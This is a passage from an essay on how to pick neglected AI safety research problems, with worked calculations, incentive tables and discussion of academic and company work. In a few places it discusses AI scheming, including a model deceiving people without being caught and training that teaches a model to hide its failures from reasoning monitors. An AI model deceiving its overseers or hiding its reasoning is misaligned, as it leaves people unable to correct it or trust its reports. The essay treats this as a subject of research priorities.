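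The helpfulness scores are much more controversial. Critch gave preference learning 1 out of 10 because AI that does what its users want is easier to sell, which leaves society less time to agree on rules. Many alignment researchers would score it far higher but could still accept that it isn't neglected.

### When every part has to work

Plenty of work on one problem can't make up for neglect of another if safety requires solving both. Suppose 800 researchers work on getting AI systems to follow instructions and have an 80% chance of success. Another 50 work on detecting hidden goals and have a 10% chance. The two outcomes are independent, and each doubling of effort adds 10 percentage points. Now 50 more researchers arrive:

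| What the 50 newcomers work on | Instructions solved | Hidden goals solved | Both solved | At least one solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 10% | 8% | 82% |
| Following instructions | 80.9% | 10% | 8.1% | 82.8% |
| Detecting hidden goals | 80% | 20% | 16% | 84% |

If safety requires both, the newcomers achieve about 90 times as much by working on hidden goals. Someone who knew only the field's total of 850 researchers would have no reason to prefer either problem. Outside help with instructions makes work on hidden goals slightly more valuable. If outsiders doubled the 800 working on instructions to 1,600, the newcomers working on hidden goals would add 9 points instead of 8.

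The last column shows what happens if solving either problem is enough. Adding 50 people still helps more on the neglected problem, because fewer people already work on it, but the advantage is only a factor of about 2.5. The case for working on neglected problems is therefore much stronger if safety has several parts that all have to work.

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* matches research agendas on its website to 13 problems that one school of thought considers central. It lists 29 agendas that might help with goals that go wrong in new situations, 24 for the difficulty of specifying human values, and 6 for corrigibility. It lists none for the possibility that any adequate plan would be too complex for people to check. An agenda with three people counts as much as one with 200. Researchers outside this school would also dispute whether all 13 problems need solving.

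Dividing a field finely enough also makes almost anything look neglected. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* defends looking at narrower categories. Its example is nuclear war, where prevention receives hundreds of millions of dollars a year but research on feeding people during a nuclear winter gets very little. A commenter who works in biotechnology replied that a neglected solution in a crowded field is more likely to be neglected for a good reason. The commenter described a start-up that had almost no competitors among companies using its particular molecules, but a great many among companies selling laboratory tests.

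The same caution applies to the count of three biorisk papers. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time staff test whether models could help people make weapons of mass destruction, and some of them have good reasons not to publish the details.

### What attracts outsiders

Outside researchers and companies have several reasons to work on safety, each with its own blind spots:

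| Source of interest | Problems it favours | Problems it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable products | Following instructions, robustness, jailbreaks | Very rare failures, and failures that users can't see |
| Liability | Harm with a clear victim and a clear culprit | Harm from many companies' systems together, and disasters too big for any company to pay for |
| Regulation | Risks that a law names | Risks that lawmakers think nobody can measure or fix |
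| Academic careers | Problems with quick, measurable results | Problems with no agreed test, or that haven't appeared yet |

Critch's calculation shows how far product reliability falls short when a single failure could be a catastrophe. If an AI operation is run a million times, each run has to be 99.99994% safe for people to be even 55% sure that nothing goes wrong. A product that works 99.9% of the time may please its customers, but it would fail about 1,000 times in a million runs.

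Andrew Critch argues that harm is easier to punish legally when one party is responsible, so companies have less reason to prevent harm that arises from interactions between several parties' systems. Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* discusses this diffusion of responsibility as a threat that commercial incentives don't address.

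Regulation could fill some of these gaps. Arb Research compares five large Western AI companies. All five have duties under SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, and four also have duties under at least part of the European Union's code of practice. These duties are recent, and safety teams still make up less than 5% of staff at each company.

Academics need results they can publish. A commenter on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* (2023) wrote that serious AI conferences usually require either a demonstration that something works or a theory that explains a known phenomenon. Research on attacks against today's chatbots can meet that standard much more easily than research on the behaviour of systems nobody has built. The standard may also explain why 94% of Silva's safety papers rely on automated metrics, while 0.8% use evidence from deployed systems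 and 0.4% audit one.

### Will companies solve the rest?

There is a reasonable case that AI companies will solve most of the safety problems that get little outside help. A company that sells agents to work unsupervised for days needs them to report truthfully what they have done, so honesty is becoming a product feature. These companies also have the strongest models and the most computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already help fund tests for scheming.

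This optimism depends on assumptions that Arb Research lists for iterative alignment, including that dangerous abilities are harder to achieve than alignment and that a model can't deceive people successfully without practice. If both are true, early attempts at deception will be clumsy, customers will complain, and developers will fix the problem before it becomes dangerous.

The opposing case is that companies fix the failures customers can see, and a model that deceives people without being caught looks to them like a good product. Training against visible failures may even teach a model to hide them, as can happen when a model is penalized for what it writes in its reasoning. Companies also differ greatly in how much effort they put into safety. Arb Research reports that Chinese developers often don't attempt even ordinary safeguards, and that they release their models' weights as soon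 as training ends.

Much of the companies' work on scheming comes from their safety teams, which makes it weaker evidence for the optimists than it seems. It is direct safety effort, so it doesn't show what people with purely commercial motives would do. Those motives will probably be enough to get companies to work on failures that are frequent and annoy paying customers, but they are much less likely to be enough for failures that are rare, hidden or harmful mainly to other people.

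### Work that others will do anyway

A researcher choosing a problem should also consider how much work others will do on it later. Suppose dangerous AI systems will arrive in ten years. A popular area has already received 1,000 person-years of work, and other people will add 9,000 by then. A neglected area has received 100, and others will add another 100. Assume the two are equally tractable and returns are logarithmic. If we count only past work, one more person-year is worth 10 times as much in the neglected area (k/100 against k/1,000). If we also count future work, it is worth 50 times as much (k/200 against k/10,000).

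This calculation assumes only the total at the end matters. Early work in a popular area is worth more than the calculation implies if later researchers build on it. But if outsiders would have produced the same result two years later, early work only makes it available two years sooner, which may be worth little if nobody needs it until year ten.

*We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* predicted that academic work would grow faster than work at safety organisations. It based this on slight evidence, namely that one lecturer at the University of Amsterdam was planning a course that would include scalable oversight and four others were reading about existential risk. The prediction has held up well for conference papers, where most of the growth since then has come from people with no known connection to a safety organisation. The essay suggested that funders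 support work substantially different from what academics will do. A commenter added that charities should usually not fund a project that is likely to win an ordinary academic grant.

A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* said that continued help from general AI research depended on alignment becoming one of the field's main interests. That is closer to happening, since safety made up 8.3% of papers at leading conferences in 2026. Most of the new interest has gone to the large areas of safety research, though, so redirecting some of it is now more valuable.

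Suppose two people spend a year building a good public test for scheming, and the teams behind 5% of 2026's 804 unconnected safety papers switch to scheming because of it. They would produce about 40 papers on scheming in a year, more than the three conferences have accepted in eight years. Some of these teams would only look for ways to raise their scores, so the designers would have to keep improving the test.

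Critch recommends instead directing outside effort toward showing that safety methods are feasible. If a method is ten years from working, companies can say that a law requiring it is unreasonable. If researchers have already shown that it is feasible, lawmakers can require it, and the companies then have to pay for the remaining work.

Someone also has to find the useful results in what outsiders publish. Another commenter on the 2023 essay expected most academic safety research to be flawed or irrelevant to extinction risk, but thought 0.05% of it might be critical. That would be about 28 of the roughly 56,000 articles in the Emerging Technology Observatory's newer data. The percentage is a guess, but if it is close to right, a safety researcher could do a lot of good by reading widely.

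### What keeps the two communities apart

Safety researchers can't direct academics who never hear from them. According to Transformer, researchers outside universities gave David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, three reasons for not publishing in the usual places. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and didn't want to. Many post on forums instead. The most selective, the Alignment Forum, requires newcomers to earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough to get in.

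Academics have stayed away partly because, until recently, most of them considered alignment a fringe subject. Naomi Saphra, a critic of "mechanistic" interpretability, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Funding also separates academics from safety groups. American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, and safety groups depend heavily on a few donors. The most important is Coefficient Giving, which has given more than $205 million for work on transformative AI since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder.

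Access to models is another obstacle, though it may be smaller than many researchers believe. Many think they need a job at a company to study the best models, but Transformer found that some company employees have little more access than academics do, and anyone with enough computing power can study the open models from China.

These barriers do the most damage in small research areas, which need critics as well as more researchers. A 2025 paper, described in Transformer, compared research on scheming to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers saw what they hoped to see. It pointed out that most of the studies reporting scheming came from a small, overlapping group of people who already expected very powerful AI soon. With so few independent researchers, a mistake could go uncorrected for years.

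Hendrycks and three colleagues tried to reach academics with *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). They left out a full discussion of existential risk because they thought many readers wouldn't be receptive to it. Hendrycks later explained how many of the same problems relate to existential risk for a forum audience. Leaving that discussion out of the paper lets academics work on a problem without first accepting an argument about human extinction. But academics who don't know why a problem matters may end up working on an easier version of it, such as stopping a chatbot from repeating a known lie instead of finding out whether it is hiding a new one.
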